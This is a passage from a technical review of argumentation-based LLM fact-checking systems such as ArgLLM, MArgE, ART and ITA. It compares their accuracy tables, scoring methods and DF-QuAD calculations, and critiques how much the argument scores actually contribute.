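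The later study of scoring methods used a corrected prompt, in which an attack requires a non-zero probability that the claim is *false*. Both studies tested Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini on the same claims. With the claim at 0.5, the two models' average accuracy over both depths and all three datasets was 0.663 with the old prompt and 0.664 with the corrected one. Individual accuracies rose or fell by up to about 0.03. The mistake evidently mattered little for these two models, though the corrected prompt still allows "N/A".

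### What the arguments add to a rated claim

ArgLLM recovers most of the lost accuracy when the model also rates the claim, but the arguments then add little. Average accuracy was 0.664 with the claim's rating alone, 0.667 with two arguments added and 0.660 with six. Adding two arguments to the rating raised accuracy in ten combinations, lowered it in six and left it unchanged in six. No change was larger than about 0.04.

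Arguments had appeared to help more in the pilot used to choose ArgLLM's prompts. Freedman and colleagues tested nine combinations of writing and scoring prompts with Mistral and Mixtral on TruthfulClaim and StrategyClaim. With the best combination, arguments raised average accuracy from 0.650 to 0.675. The average gain across all nine was only about 0.01, so part of the best combination's gain was probably luck. In the main experiment, Mistral and Mixtral still gained just under 0.02 on those two datasets. The other five models gained less than 0.001 on the same datasets, apparently because prompts chosen for Mistral and Mixtral did not suit them.

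The choice of prompts also put the neutral-claim version at a disadvantage. In the pilot, with the claim set at 0.5, the winning combination averaged 0.613, while another combination reached 0.638 using the rejected scoring prompt, which asked for a "quality score". With a third writing prompt, that same scoring prompt took Mixtral to 0.770 on TruthfulClaim, compared with 0.745 when Mixtral rated the claim alone using the prompt that Freedman and colleagues chose. The 0.770 is weak evidence because it is the best of nine results on only 200 claims, but it suggests that argument scores can sometimes help more than the main table shows.

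### MArgE and the hidden vote

Ng and colleagues tested MArgE on the same three datasets, again with 500 balanced claims each. Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 Mini wrote the arguments, and GPT-4o mini scored them. The MArgE figures are averages of three runs, while each baseline figure is the better result from direct questioning or chain of thought.

| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
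|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the three writers | 0.724 | 0.642 | 0.570 |
| MArgE, claim at 0.5, one layer | 0.715 | 0.695 | 0.580 |
| MArgE, claim at 0.5, two layers | 0.689 | 0.685 | 0.574 |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 0.802 | 0.794 | 0.760 |
| MArgE, claim rated, one layer | 0.837 | 0.797 | 0.715 |
| MArgE, claim rated, two layers | 0.837 | 0.804 | 0.733 |

Having GPT-4o mini rate the claim as well as the arguments added 13.3 percentage points on average, far more than any other design choice. Ng and colleagues present the claim rating as a richer signal for the argument graph. But GPT-4o mini is also much better at these tests than the three models that wrote the arguments, and rating the claim puts its own judgement of the claim at the centre of the graph.

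In a fairer comparison, against GPT-4o mini, the finished MArgE system with one layer was 3.5 points better on TruthfulClaim, about equal on StrategyClaim and 4.5 points worse on MedClaim. Averaged over the three datasets, MArgE scored 0.783 with one layer and 0.791 with two, while GPT-4o mini scored 0.785. The gain on TruthfulClaim may be real, since MArgE's accuracy varied little between runs on that dataset, but a 95% confidence interval for a single accuracy near 0.8 on 500 claims is about ±0.035. Ng and colleagues suggest that the medical results suffered because the small models lack specialist knowledge. They do not include the accuracy of GPT-4o mini's five-label rating of the claim without any arguments in their comparisons, which would show more precisely what the arguments contribute.

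With the claim set at 0.5, MArgE did no better than the writers' plain majority vote on TruthfulClaim and only one point better on MedClaim, even though it had help from a stronger model. It beat the vote by 5.3 points on StrategyClaim, where the scores may have helped.

Even there, the scores may not explain the whole result, because the number of arguments on each side also carries information. Unlike ArgLLM, MArgE lets each writer choose how to divide up to three arguments between the two sides. Ng and colleagues told Llama and Phi to write mostly agreeing arguments if they judged the claim more likely true, and mostly disagreeing ones if they judged it more likely false. Mistral's instructions only mention considering both perspectives. Two of the three writers therefore indicate their own verdict through the number of arguments they write on each side, before any argument is scored.

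Suppose Llama writes three arguments for a claim, Phi writes two for and one against, and Mistral writes one for and two against, making six supporters and three attackers. If all the scores are equal, DF-QuAD in effect counts arguments, so the claim comes out true. If the supporters each score 0.50, three equally scored attackers would each need more than 0.75 to reverse the verdict.

A constant-score control would measure how much of MArgE's accuracy comes from this count, but Ng and colleagues do not report one. It only requires giving every argument a score of 0.50 and rerunning the formula on the existing graphs. If the result came close to the majority vote, the scores would add almost nothing on two of the three datasets. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* reports such a control for a later system that also lets the writer choose the number of arguments. Accuracy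 was 0.555 with constant scores and 0.585 with prompted ones.

In another comparison, Ng and colleagues replaced both the scores and the formula with a debate. Two of the small models debated each claim for three rounds, one defending the correct answer and the other opposing it, and GPT-4o mini read the debate and gave the verdict. With Llama and Phi on TruthfulClaim, accuracy was 0.822 or 0.842 when Llama defended the correct answer, depending on which model spoke first, and 0.684 or 0.594 when Phi defended it. MArgE scored 0.818 with the same two models as writers.

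The better debate figures depend on giving the stronger debater the correct side, which nobody can do without knowing the answer. The debate's accuracy averaged 0.736 over the four arrangements, so MArgE did better than a debate would in practice, at least on this dataset. But MArgE's verdicts included GPT-4o mini's own rating of the claim, and GPT-4o mini's accuracy was 0.802 without any arguments. Scoring the arguments one at a time also used more tokens. With Llama and Mistral as writers, GPT-4o mini processed about 4,000 input tokens per claim for one-layer MArgE and about 520 for the debate.

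### Four ways to score an argument

Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, kept ArgLLM's structure and changed the scoring method. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini on the same 500 claims per dataset, with two or six arguments and with the claim either fixed at 0.5 or rated, for a total of 36 configurations. One method was ArgLLM's usual one, direct prompting, in which the model states its confidence in an argument. The three alternatives all start by having the model generate ten responses to the same input, here the request for an argument, and then measure how much the responses agree:

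- *Semantic entropy* groups responses that mean the same thing and measures how widely the model's probability is spread over the groups.
- *Eccentricity* places the responses in a mathematical space, with responses that imply each other close together, and takes their average distance from the centre.
- *LUQ* (long-text uncertainty quantification) compares every pair of responses. It counts them as similar if a separate language model finds that one implies the other more strongly than it contradicts it.

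If the groups have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

semantic entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

In this simplified example, the ten responses are equally probable. The entropy is 0 if all ten make the same point, 0.50 (in natural logarithms) if eight make one point and two make another, and 2.30 if all ten differ. Higher entropy means more uncertainty, so the argument gets a lower score.

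Agreement between responses is an odd measure of an argument's strength. The alternatives were designed to detect when a model is unsure of an answer, but a request for an argument rarely has just one right answer. A model may repeat the same stock argument for a popular myth ten times, and it may look unsure of a true claim because it gives ten different good arguments for it.

Direct prompting had the highest accuracy in 25 of the 36 configurations, including one tie, and was never significantly worse than the best method. LUQ was best in ten, and semantic entropy and eccentricity in one each. The table gives average accuracies over the datasets and depths. GPT-4o mini has no results for semantic entropy because the software could not get the probabilities it needs from that model.

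| Scoring method | Llama and Gemma, claim at 0.5 | Llama and Gemma, claim rated | GPT-4o mini, claim at 0.5 | GPT-4o mini, claim rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 0.622 | 0.646 | 0.688 | 0.757 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.543 | 0.637 | – | – |
| Eccentricity | 0.501 | 0.614 | 0.522 | 0.705 |
| LUQ | 0.568 | 0.641 | 0.588 | 0.734 |

The methods' results differ much less when the model rates the claim than when the claim starts at 0.5. For Llama and Gemma, semantic entropy trails direct prompting by 0.079 when the claim starts at 0.5, but by only 0.009 when the model rates it. The gap shrinks because Zhou and colleagues always used direct prompting to score the claim itself. The other methods need text that the model generated, so they can score the arguments but not the claims, which come from the datasets.

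The clearest case is Gemma 2 on TruthfulClaim with two arguments. When semantic entropy scored the arguments and the claim's score was fixed at 0.5, accuracy was 0.516, which random guessing on 500 claims could easily produce. When Gemma rated the claim instead, accuracy rose to 0.746, the best of the four methods in that configuration. In earlier tests by Freedman and colleagues, Gemma 2 had already reached 0.74 on these claims by rating them without arguments, so the 0.746 alone does not show that semantic entropy was the best way to score its arguments.

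The overall count is misleading for the same reason. Direct prompting was best or tied for best in 16 of the 18 configurations with a neutral claim, but in only 9 of the 18 with a rated claim.

### How far normalisation explains the gap

The alternatives produce raw scores that can fall outside the range 0 to 1, so Zhou and colleagues sorted the arguments into 20 bins of roughly equal size and spaced the bins evenly from 0 to 1. This turns each score into a rank. About half the arguments get less than 0.5 even if all of them are good, and two nearly identical raw scores can end up far apart if many others lie between them. Zhou and colleagues did not bin the directly prompted scores, and they acknowledge that binning probably harmed the alternatives.

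Binning can't have reduced accuracy much in the simplest setting, where the claim is at 0.5 and has two arguments. The verdict there depends only on which argument scores higher, and binning can create ties but never reverse the order. If the two raw scores were unrelated, they would share a bin about 5% of the time, and half of those ties would still get the right verdict. Binning would then lower accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points, whereas Gemma's semantic entropy was 16.6 points behind direct prompting on TruthfulClaim. The loss could be larger if the two arguments about a claim usually had similar raw scores.

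Binning can reduce accuracy more when the model rates the claim, because it spreads even meaningless scores over the whole range. Suppose GPT-4o mini rates every claim at 0.95 or 0.05 and is right 79% of the time, its accuracy in the earlier test. If the two argument scores are random and evenly spread, the argument opposing the rating will outscore the other by more than 0.474 for 13.8% of claims, which is enough to reverse the verdict. Accuracy would drop to 0.79 × 0.862 + 0.21 × 0.138 = 0.71. The measured accuracy with eccentricity and two arguments was 0.722.

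The same calculation predicts about 0.67 for Gemma with semantic entropy, well below the measured 0.746, so random scores don't explain every result. Perhaps Gemma's two arguments about a claim often received similar scores, in which case Gemma's rating of the claim would have determined the outcome.

Zhou and colleagues ran each configuration only once. They calculated confidence intervals by resampling the 500 claims, so the intervals reflect how much the results depend on the choice of claims but not how much they would vary in a second run. The simplified version of LUQ compared whole responses, whereas the original splits them into sentences. A fuller version might do better.

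Zhou and colleagues also measured Brier scores by treating the claim's final strength as a probability. Direct prompting had the best Brier score in 18 of the 36 configurations, LUQ in nine, semantic entropy in seven and eccentricity in two. They take their results as support for the view that stated confidence can be well calibrated. For GPT-4o mini, Brier scores of 0.135 to 0.225 are consistent with that view. But on a balanced dataset, answering 0.5 for every claim gives 0.25, and direct prompting did worse than that in 11 configurations, all with Llama or Gemma.

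Rating the claim sometimes improved accuracy while making the final strengths less reliable. For Llama on StrategyClaim with two arguments, accuracy rose from 0.594 to 0.600, but the Brier score worsened from 0.239 to 0.324 as the strengths for wrong verdicts moved closer to 0 or 1.

### Tests with a newer model

The models in these three studies date from 2024 or earlier. Han and colleagues ran ArgLLM on a current model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using the code from the study of scoring methods. Their 2,186 test items come from six collections of debates. The model reads a discussion and judges a claim about its outcome, such as which side won or whether a Wikipedia page was deleted. This task differs from fact-checking, although every item has a known answer.

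With the claim's score set to 0.5, ArgLLM's accuracy was 0.657 with two arguments and 0.646 with six. Asking DeepSeek directly gave an accuracy of 0.744. This gap is somewhat larger than the average gap in the 2024 tests, so using a newer model did not remove the problem, at least on this task.

Han and colleagues then built Qnt-Arg, a system in which the model writes arguments from the viewpoint of each speaker in the debate. They removed its parts one at a time. They also tested scoring the claim itself with a "decision model", which returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers.

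| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek asked directly | 0.744 |
| Decision model asked directly | 0.770 |
| Vote by the speakers' positions, no scores | 0.718 |
| Qnt-Arg, claim at 0.5, one score per argument | 0.724 |
| Qnt-Arg, claim at 0.5, separate scores for argument and link | 0.748 |
| Qnt-Arg, claim rated by DeepSeek, separate scores | 0.753 |
| Qnt-Arg, claim rated by the decision model, separate scores | 0.784 |

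The vote by position, which counts how many of the speakers' first arguments support the claim, comes close to a constant-score control. Adding a second layer of arguments and a single score for each argument raised accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. Scoring each argument and its link to the claim separately brought the total gain to 2.9 points, but some of that may come from the second layer.

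Setting the claim's score to 0.5 lowered accuracy by 3.7 points in Qnt-Arg, a much smaller drop than in MArgE. With these arguments and separate scores, the neutral version matched DeepSeek's direct answer. Adding the graph to a rated claim raised accuracy by 0.9 points over DeepSeek alone and 1.4 points over the decision model alone. Most of that gain came from claims the decision model was unsure about. When its confidence in either answer was at least 0.8, the arguments corrected 25 wrong verdicts and introduced 33 new errors.

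The formula also improved accuracy. When Han and colleagues had DeepSeek produce the verdict from the same graph, scores and initial rating, accuracy was 0.751, compared with 0.784 with the formula.

For factual claims, they tested ArgRAG, a system that builds its graph from retrieved passages rather than generated arguments. Its original version gives every passage a score of 0.5, so replacing those values with a model's scores is a direct test of what the scores add. These are the accuracies with five passages per claim on three fact-checking datasets:

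| Method | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArgRAG, every score 0.5 | 0.687 | 0.635 | 0.810 |
| ArgRAG, model's scores | 0.691 | 0.680 | 0.825 |
| DeepSeek reading the same passages | 0.769 | 0.765 | 0.844 |

Scoring improved the argument graph's results on all three datasets, by 0.3 to 4.5 points, and by 0.3 to 3.5 points with ten passages. In both settings, DeepSeek still did better on every dataset when it read the passages and answered without a graph.

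### Accuracy and inspectable verdicts

Freedman and colleagues argue that accuracy may not capture ArgLLM's most important features, its traceable and contestable verdicts. These features could justify a small loss of accuracy.

How much accuracy is lost in exchange for an explanation depends on the version of the system. When the claim starts at 0.5, the arguments determine the verdict and the graph explains all of it, but average accuracy is 0.610, compared with 0.673 for direct questioning. When the model rates the claim, accuracy rises to 0.667, but much of the explanation is then the claim's own score, which comes with no reasons. A user who sees that a claim started at 0.95 and finished at 0.93 can tell that the arguments hardly mattered and that the model already believed the claim. A chain of thought doesn't reliably show this. *ARGORA* partly guards against a starting score dominating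 the arguments by excluding base scores of exactly 0 and 1.

Inspection could also make up for the lower accuracy if users corrected enough mistakes. On MedClaim, GPT-4o mini got 310 of 500 verdicts right with the claim's score set to 0.5 and two arguments, and 370 when asked directly. To match the direct result, users would have to correct 60 of the 190 wrong verdicts, almost a third, without changing any right ones. They would need medical knowledge and a willingness to read hundreds of graphs. Freedman and colleagues and Ng and colleagues both leave tests with human users to future work, so their experiments don't show how many errors people would catch.

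An explanation can also be faithful when the scores behind it are not sensible. In the test of Gemma 2 with semantic entropy and a neutral claim, the formula correctly derived all 500 verdicts from the scores in its graph, so a reader who checked the arithmetic would have found no errors, but the verdicts were about as accurate as guesses.

Zhou and colleagues also warn that someone with an agenda could deliberately design a scoring method that favours it, install it secretly and use the resulting graphs to persuade people. The formula would use the biased scores exactly as given, so they say that anyone who presents ArgLLM's output should disclose how the system produced its scores.

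## Experiments with compared and trained scores

The scoring methods tested so far rate one argument at a time, and the scorer gets no feedback on whether its ratings lead to a correct verdict. ART, published in 2026, instead has a model compare opposing arguments directly. Inference-time argumentation (ITA), published the same year, trains the scorer on claims with known answers. Both still compute the verdict with DF-QuAD.

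### A tournament between the two sides

Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *ART*, describe a system with six steps. ART is short for Adaptive Reasoning Trees.

1. A model writes the same number of arguments for and against the claim. It can then do the same for each of those arguments.
2. A judge model gives each argument a score from 0 to 1, using a prompt much like ArgLLM's.
3. The judge sees each supporter alongside each attacker of the same statement and picks the stronger one, or answers "TIE".
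4. The Bradley-Terry model turns the wins into relative scores, which add up to 1 across all the arguments about that statement.
5. A blend parameter, λ, combines the two kinds of score: weight = (1 − λ) × score + λ × relative score.
6. DF-QuAD computes the claim's final strength from the weights, and a strength above 0.5 means "true".

With λ at 0, the comparisons have no effect and the method is the same as ArgLLM's. With λ at 1, only the comparisons count. Wadhwa and colleagues tested λ at 1 and 0.5. They argue that models use a numerical scale inconsistently when rating arguments in isolation, and that picking the stronger of two arguments is easier.

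The judge never compares two arguments on the same side. The published algorithm also makes each comparison only once, with the two sides in a fixed order. In tests by Panickssery and colleagues, order strongly affected such choices. A judge that tends to pick the first argument would favour the same side of every claim.

### When one comparison decides the verdict

In the main experiments each claim has one supporter and one attacker, so the judge makes a single comparison. If it picks a winner, the Bradley-Terry model gives that argument a relative score of 1 and the other 0. With λ at 0.5,

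winner's weight = (1 + winner's score) / 2

loser's weight = loser's score / 2

The winner's weight is therefore at least 0.5 and the loser's at most 0.5. If the claim's own score is also 0.5, the comparison alone determines the verdict, except in the extreme case where the winner scored 0 and the loser 1. The scores only affect how far the claim's final strength is from 0.5. When the supporter wins, that strength is 0.75 + (s − a)/4, where s and a are the scores of the supporter and the attacker. The loser's score would have to exceed the winner's by more than λ/(1 − λ) to overturn a comparison. This threshold is 0.25 when λ is 0.2, but 1 when λ is 0.5, and two scores between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1.

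Given the same comparisons, the blend should therefore produce the same verdicts as the comparisons alone. But the reported accuracies differ in all 27 combinations of writer, judge and dataset, once by 15.4 percentage points. A claim score other than 0.5 would explain little of this, because it could change the blended verdict only when the losing argument had the higher score.

Ties are a more likely cause. The algorithm records no win for either side after a tie, which leaves the relative scores undefined. If the software then treated the two arguments as equal, using comparisons alone would leave the claim at 0.5 and label it false, while in the blend the scores would determine the label. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that blending stabilizes the Bradley-Terry estimates, but the scores may only be breaking ties. Differences between separate runs could also contribute.

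The paper's worked example does not match its formula. In the example, a medical claim has two arguments that start with equal scores. After the comparison, the supporter has a weight of 0.7 and the attacker 0.4, and the claim rises from 0.5 to 0.8. With an own score of 0.5, however, DF-QuAD gives 0.5 + (0.7 − 0.4)/2 = 0.65. The claim would need an own score of about 0.71 to reach 0.8, but then it would already have counted as true before the comparison.

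The weights are also puzzling. With λ at 0.5, scores of 0.6 and relative scores of 0.8 and 0.2 would produce them, as if the supporter had won four of five comparisons. A single win would give weights of 0.8 and 0.3 and a claim strength of 0.75. The verdict is "true" in every version, so only the displayed strength is in doubt.

### The comparison and the judge

Wadhwa and colleagues tested ART on claims from the same three sources as ArgLLM. They used Llama 3.3 70B and four smaller models (two Llama models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral). Each smaller model wrote arguments, and either the same model or the 70B model judged them. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the three datasets.

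| Method | Smaller models judge themselves | Smaller models write, 70B judges | 70B writes and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only (ArgLLM) | 57.3 | 63.9 | 68.2 |
| Comparisons only | 56.9 | 66.1 | 74.5 |
| Blend | 59.4 | 67.6 | 74.7 |
| Writer asked directly | 59.2 | 59.2 | 79.5 |
| Writer with chain of thought | 62.4 | 62.4 | 80.1 |

When the smaller models judged themselves, comparisons alone did no better than scores alone. With the 70B judge, comparisons beat scores by 2.2 points, or by 6.4 points when that model also wrote the arguments. Comparing seems to help only if the judge is good enough to pick the right winner.

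Changing the judge raised accuracy by 8.2 points for the blend and 6.6 points for the plain scores, a larger effect than changing the method. Wadhwa and colleagues attribute the benefit partly to separating the writer from the judge, but the new 70B judge is also a much stronger model. When asked directly, it beat every combination in which it judged a smaller writer, on all three datasets. As with MArgE, the gain over the weak writers may come mostly from the strong model's own knowledge of the claims.

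Blending in the scores raised average accuracy over the 27 combinations from 62.9% with comparisons alone to 64.7%, a relative improvement of about 3%. Nearly a third of that gain comes from one combination, in which Llama 3.1 8B judged its own arguments on TruthfulQA and its accuracy rose from 52.8% to 68.2%. Differences of one or two points in a single result are within the sampling error for 500 claims. Some MedClaim accuracies, such as 53.68%, are impossible with 500 claims but fit 475, so the results probably leave out some of that dataset.

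ART's final strengths are also more spread out than ArgLLM's, and Wadhwa and colleagues describe them as more decisive and better calibrated. The blend would produce that spread even if the judge chose winners at random. For example, two arguments with equal scores leave the claim at 0.5 in ArgLLM but move it to 0.25 or 0.75 in ART. With comparisons alone, every claim that has a winner ends at 0 or 1, which is badly overconfident for verdicts that are right about two thirds of the time.

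### Wider and deeper graphs

A second argument on each side made almost no difference on average. With the 70B judge, the blend's accuracy over all five writers was 69.0% with one argument per side and 69.1% with two. Adding a second layer of arguments lowered ART's accuracy sharply, to 56.3%. ArgLLM reached 65.7% with the same structure and beat ART in all 15 combinations of writer and dataset.

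Forcing each comparison to have a winner may explain the fall. For example, if every argument scores 0.8 and the supporter beats the attacker in the first layer, their weights are 0.9 and 0.4. The objection to the supporter and the argument defending the attacker might then win their comparisons in the second layer. Each win creates a gap of 0.5 between the two sides, so DF-QuAD lowers the supporter to 0.45 and raises the attacker to 0.70. The claim finishes at 0.375 because the second layer has reversed the effect of the first-layer comparison, which bears directly on the claim.

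With equal scores, this reversal happens whenever both lower comparisons are wrong. If those comparisons were no better than coin flips, a quarter of all verdicts would be reversed, and an accuracy of 69% would drop to about 60%. The measured drop is somewhat larger.

Relative scores also get smaller on average as the graph gets wider, whatever the quality of the arguments. Because they add up to 1, they average 0.5 with two arguments, 0.25 with four and 0.1 with ten. An unbeaten argument can also have a relative score close to 1. Suppose one of two supporters beats both attackers and the other loses to both. Each side has won two of the four comparisons, but the unbeaten supporter's relative score approaches 1 and the others approach 0. With λ at 1, the claim's score ends up close to 1.

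### Training a scorer through the formula

ITA, described in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, comes from the group that built ArgLLM. A model writes any number of arguments for and against a claim, in a single layer, and the claim's own score stays at 0.5. The verdict has three possible values:

- false if the final strength is 1/3 or less
- true if it is 2/3 or more
- uncertain in between

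For a claim that starts at 0.5, one side must therefore outscore the other by at least 1/3 for the claim to be judged true or false. In ArgLLM's simplest setting, a claim with a supporter at 0.70 and an attacker at 0.60 is judged true, but here it remains uncertain.

The scorer is Qwen3-8B, an open model, with a small network attached that reads the model's internal activations and returns a number. Training has two phases. In the first, the language model stays fixed while the attached network learns to reproduce the scores that Qwen gives when prompted. In the second, both parts learn from claims labelled true, false or uncertain. No one labels the arguments. The system scores them, runs DF-QuAD and compares the result with the target:

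loss = (final strength − target)²

The target is 1 for a true claim, 0.5 for an uncertain one and 0 for a false one. Because DF-QuAD is differentiable, the software can calculate how a small change in each argument's score would change the loss, and adjust the scorer accordingly. *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Case-Based Reasoning* (2025) had already trained with a differentiable argumentation formula, but on given arguments rather than arguments written by a language model.

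For a true claim with a supporter scored 0.60 and an attacker scored 0.50, DF-QuAD gives 0.55, so the loss is (1 − 0.55)² = 0.2025. Training raises the supporter's score and lowers the attacker's, with gradients of equal size. If the claim had several other strong supporters, saturation would make the gradient for the first supporter very small.

Training pushes up the score of a poor supporting argument for a true claim as much as that of a good one. Over many claims, the pushes cancel out for features that are equally common on the right and wrong sides, so the features that remain are those associated with being right. For a single supporting argument, and leaving aside uncertain claims, the score that minimises the average loss is 2P − 1, where P is the probability that the claim is true given the scorer's input. If P is 0.8, the best score is 0.60, which DF-QuAD turns into a final strength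 of 0.8. Training can therefore correct the overconfidence that results from giving DF-QuAD 0.8 as the score. Unlike Platt scaling, it can also change the order of the arguments.

Two optional terms make the scorer respect the arguments themselves. The ranking term uses sets of four arguments on the same side of a claim, which GPT-5 wrote in descending order of quality. For each pair in a set, the penalty is

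max(0, 0.1 − (stronger argument's score − weaker argument's score))

If the stronger argument gets 0.72 and the weaker one 0.70, the penalty is 0.08, and it falls to zero once the gap reaches 0.1. ITA's designers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort the arguments twice from a random order, and kept only those it put in the intended order both times. The consistency term is the variance of the scores for three paraphrases of one argument. Scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 would give a penalty of about 0.007.

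### Results with the arguments held fixed

The first test set, TFU (for "true, false, uncertain"), has 750 claims divided almost evenly among the three labels. The second has 1,746 real-world claims from AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset. Because 1,190 of these claims are false, the AVeriTeC figures are balanced accuracies, the average of the accuracies on the three labels. Answering "false" every time would score 0.333.

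The argument-based methods in the table all use the same arguments, which Qwen3-8B wrote without extra training, so only the scores differ. "Ranking" is the Spearman correlation with the intended order in 149 new sets of arguments. "Variance" is the average variance between paraphrases.

| Method | TFU | AVeriTeC | Ranking | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.635 | 0.454 | – | – |
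| Direct answer, fine-tuned on labels | 0.659 | 0.446 | – | – |
| Direct answer, reinforcement learning | 0.592 | 0.485 | – | – |
| Every argument at 0.5 | 0.555 | 0.405 | – | – |
| Prompted scores | 0.585 | 0.406 | 0.878 | 0.013 |
| Trained on Qwen's arguments | 0.588 | 0.415 | 0.525 | 0.007 |
| The same, with both extra terms | 0.590 | 0.471 | 0.944 | 0.005 |
| Trained on GPT-5's arguments | 0.677 | 0.460 | 0.709 | 0.008 |
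| The same, with both extra terms | 0.584 | 0.466 | 0.921 | 0.006 |

Replacing constant scores with prompted ones added 3.0 percentage points on TFU and 0.1 on AVeriTeC. The 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily. On TFU they are 0.519–0.591 with constant scores and 0.549–0.620 with prompted scores, and on AVeriTeC they are 0.382–0.427 and 0.381–0.430, respectively. The untrained system gets most of its correct answers without information from the scorer.

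The constant-score result is well above chance because the numbers of arguments are informative, as in MArgE. ITA's prompt instructs the model to include only arguments it finds valid and convincing, so the model can write few supporters for a claim it judges doubtful. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) similarly found that Llama 3.1 sometimes refused to write supporting documents for claims it judged false.

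When every argument scores 0.5, a claim is rated true or false only if just one side has arguments, or if one side has a single argument and the other has three or more. Otherwise it is uncertain. A different constant would change these rules. For example, a single supporting argument that scores 0.5 puts the claim at 0.75, but one that scores 0.2 puts it at 0.60, which is uncertain. A better-chosen constant might therefore have beaten 0.555. In a two-way system that starts each claim at 0.5, any constant above 0 and below 1 would give the same verdict.

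Training made a larger difference. The scorer trained on GPT-5's arguments without the extra terms reached 0.677 on TFU (interval 0.643–0.712) and 0.460 on AVeriTeC (0.431–0.488). Neither interval overlaps with the one for prompted scores, although on AVeriTeC the two are only 0.001 apart. This scorer had also been the best of the four on separate validation claims, so its lead is less likely to be luck.

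The first phase of training alone gave 0.588 and 0.410, so nearly all the improvement came from the claim labels. The intervals account for the choice of test claims but not for variation from retraining the scorer. On TFU, none of the other three trained scorers beat the prompted scores by more than half a point.

On TFU, the best scorer's lead over the fine-tuned direct answer (0.659, interval 0.624–0.692) was within the margin of error. On AVeriTeC, the strongest direct method was ahead, at 0.485 (0.461–0.511).

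ITA's designers also trained the writer with reinforcement learning, rewarding arguments that led to the correct verdict. With prompted scores, this raised accuracy to only 0.591 and 0.426. With the best trained scorer, the trained writer reached 0.668 and 0.458, slightly worse than the same scorer with an untrained writer.

### A second model and another formula

The designers repeated the main experiments with Gemma 4 E4B, a smaller open model. Its prompted scores were more useful than Qwen's on TFU, where they raised accuracy from 0.404 with constant scores to 0.492. On AVeriTeC they lowered it slightly, from 0.370 to 0.364. Training on Gemma's own arguments, without the extra terms, raised accuracy to 0.517 on TFU and 0.404 on AVeriTeC. Asking Gemma directly was still more accurate, at 0.524 on TFU and 0.444 on AVeriTeC.

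The scorer trained on GPT-5's arguments without the extra terms was the best method for Qwen, but with Gemma it got 0.491 and 0.370, no better than the stronger of the two untrained options. The gain from training through the formula therefore depends on the model as well as on the training arguments.

The designers then retrained the four Qwen scorers with the quadratic energy model in place of DF-QuAD.

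| Training | TFU, DF-QuAD | TFU, quadratic energy | AVeriTeC, DF-QuAD | AVeriTeC, quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's arguments | 0.588 | 0.568 | 0.415 | 0.464 |
| With both extra terms | 0.590 | 0.611 | 0.471 | 0.445 |
| GPT-5's arguments | 0.677 | 0.681 | 0.460 | 0.445 |
| With both extra terms | 0.584 | 0.680 | 0.466 | 0.458 |

Neither formula is clearly better. But the high TFU result now appears for both scorers trained on GPT-5's arguments, so it looks less like an accident of one training run. Tuning the thresholds on the training data changed the results of the four DF-QuAD scorers by at most three percentage points.

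### Better verdicts from a worse ranking

The scorer with the best TFU verdicts was less reliable than the prompted scorer at putting arguments in their intended order, with a correlation of 0.709 compared with 0.878. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments that a scorer that measures argument quality better does not necessarily lead to better verdicts.

This result is possible because the ranking test compares arguments on the same side of one claim, whereas a verdict depends on the difference between the sides. Suppose a true claim has three supporters whose scores should be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in order of quality, and three equally well-written attackers. A scorer that rewards good writing gives both sides the same scores, which leaves the claim uncertain. Another scorer might give the supporters 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, which reverses their correct order, but give each attacker only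 0.2. The claim then gets a final score of 0.75 and is correctly labelled true.

The intended order also reflects quality as defined by GPT-5's output and filtered by Claude, so people or other models might weigh some features differently. Better ranking does not always accompany worse verdicts. The scorer with the best ranking, 0.944, also had the best AVeriTeC result in the main comparison. With the quadratic energy model, the extra terms barely lowered the TFU result of the scorer trained on GPT-5's arguments.

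The improvement has two main explanations. The scorer may have learned *evidential weight*, meaning which arguments tend to appear on the correct side. Or it may have learned to recognise true claims and score their arguments to match. ITA's loss would reward this whenever the scorer was right about the claim. The same risk applies to ArgLLM's scorer, which also sees the claim.

The model's activations contain a signal it could use for this. In *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*, Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, to separate true claims from false ones without any evidence. Their method's AUROC averaged 0.777 over nine datasets but was only 0.667 on AVeriTeC, so recognition plausibly contributes to accuracy there but is unreliable.

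Results on both diagnostic tests changed in the direction expected from recognition. A scorer that paid less attention to the argument would vary less between paraphrases and be worse at ranking, as both scorers trained without the extra terms were. Their accuracy on the two test sets is also not far from that of the model fine-tuned to answer directly. But a correlation of 0.709 with the intended order means that the argument's wording still considerably influenced the scores, and a scorer that had learned real evidential weight might produce similar results.

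TFU allows another shortcut. Its true and false claims come from StrategyClaim, while its uncertain ones come from a collection of debate topics, such as whether robots in manufacturing improve product quality. The uncertain claims in the training data also have their own source, so a scorer could learn to recognise debate topics and give both sides similar scores. A system that labelled all 250 debate topics uncertain and guessed evenly between true and false for the rest would get 500 of 750 right on average, an accuracy of 0.667. The best trained scorer got 0.677. It may not have used this shortcut, and separate accuracies for the three labels would show whether it did. The shortcut should be much less useful on AVeriTeC, which takes all its labels from a single collection. Consistent with this, the best TFU scorer's gain over prompted scores was smaller there, at 5.4 points compared with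 9.2 on TFU.

Training on labels for groups of items has a known weakness of this kind. *Multiple Instance Learning* (2016), a survey of such methods, explains that a model can classify every group correctly while misclassifying individual items. In ITA, each group is a claim with its arguments, and the labels never indicate which arguments were sound.

### Tests for recognition

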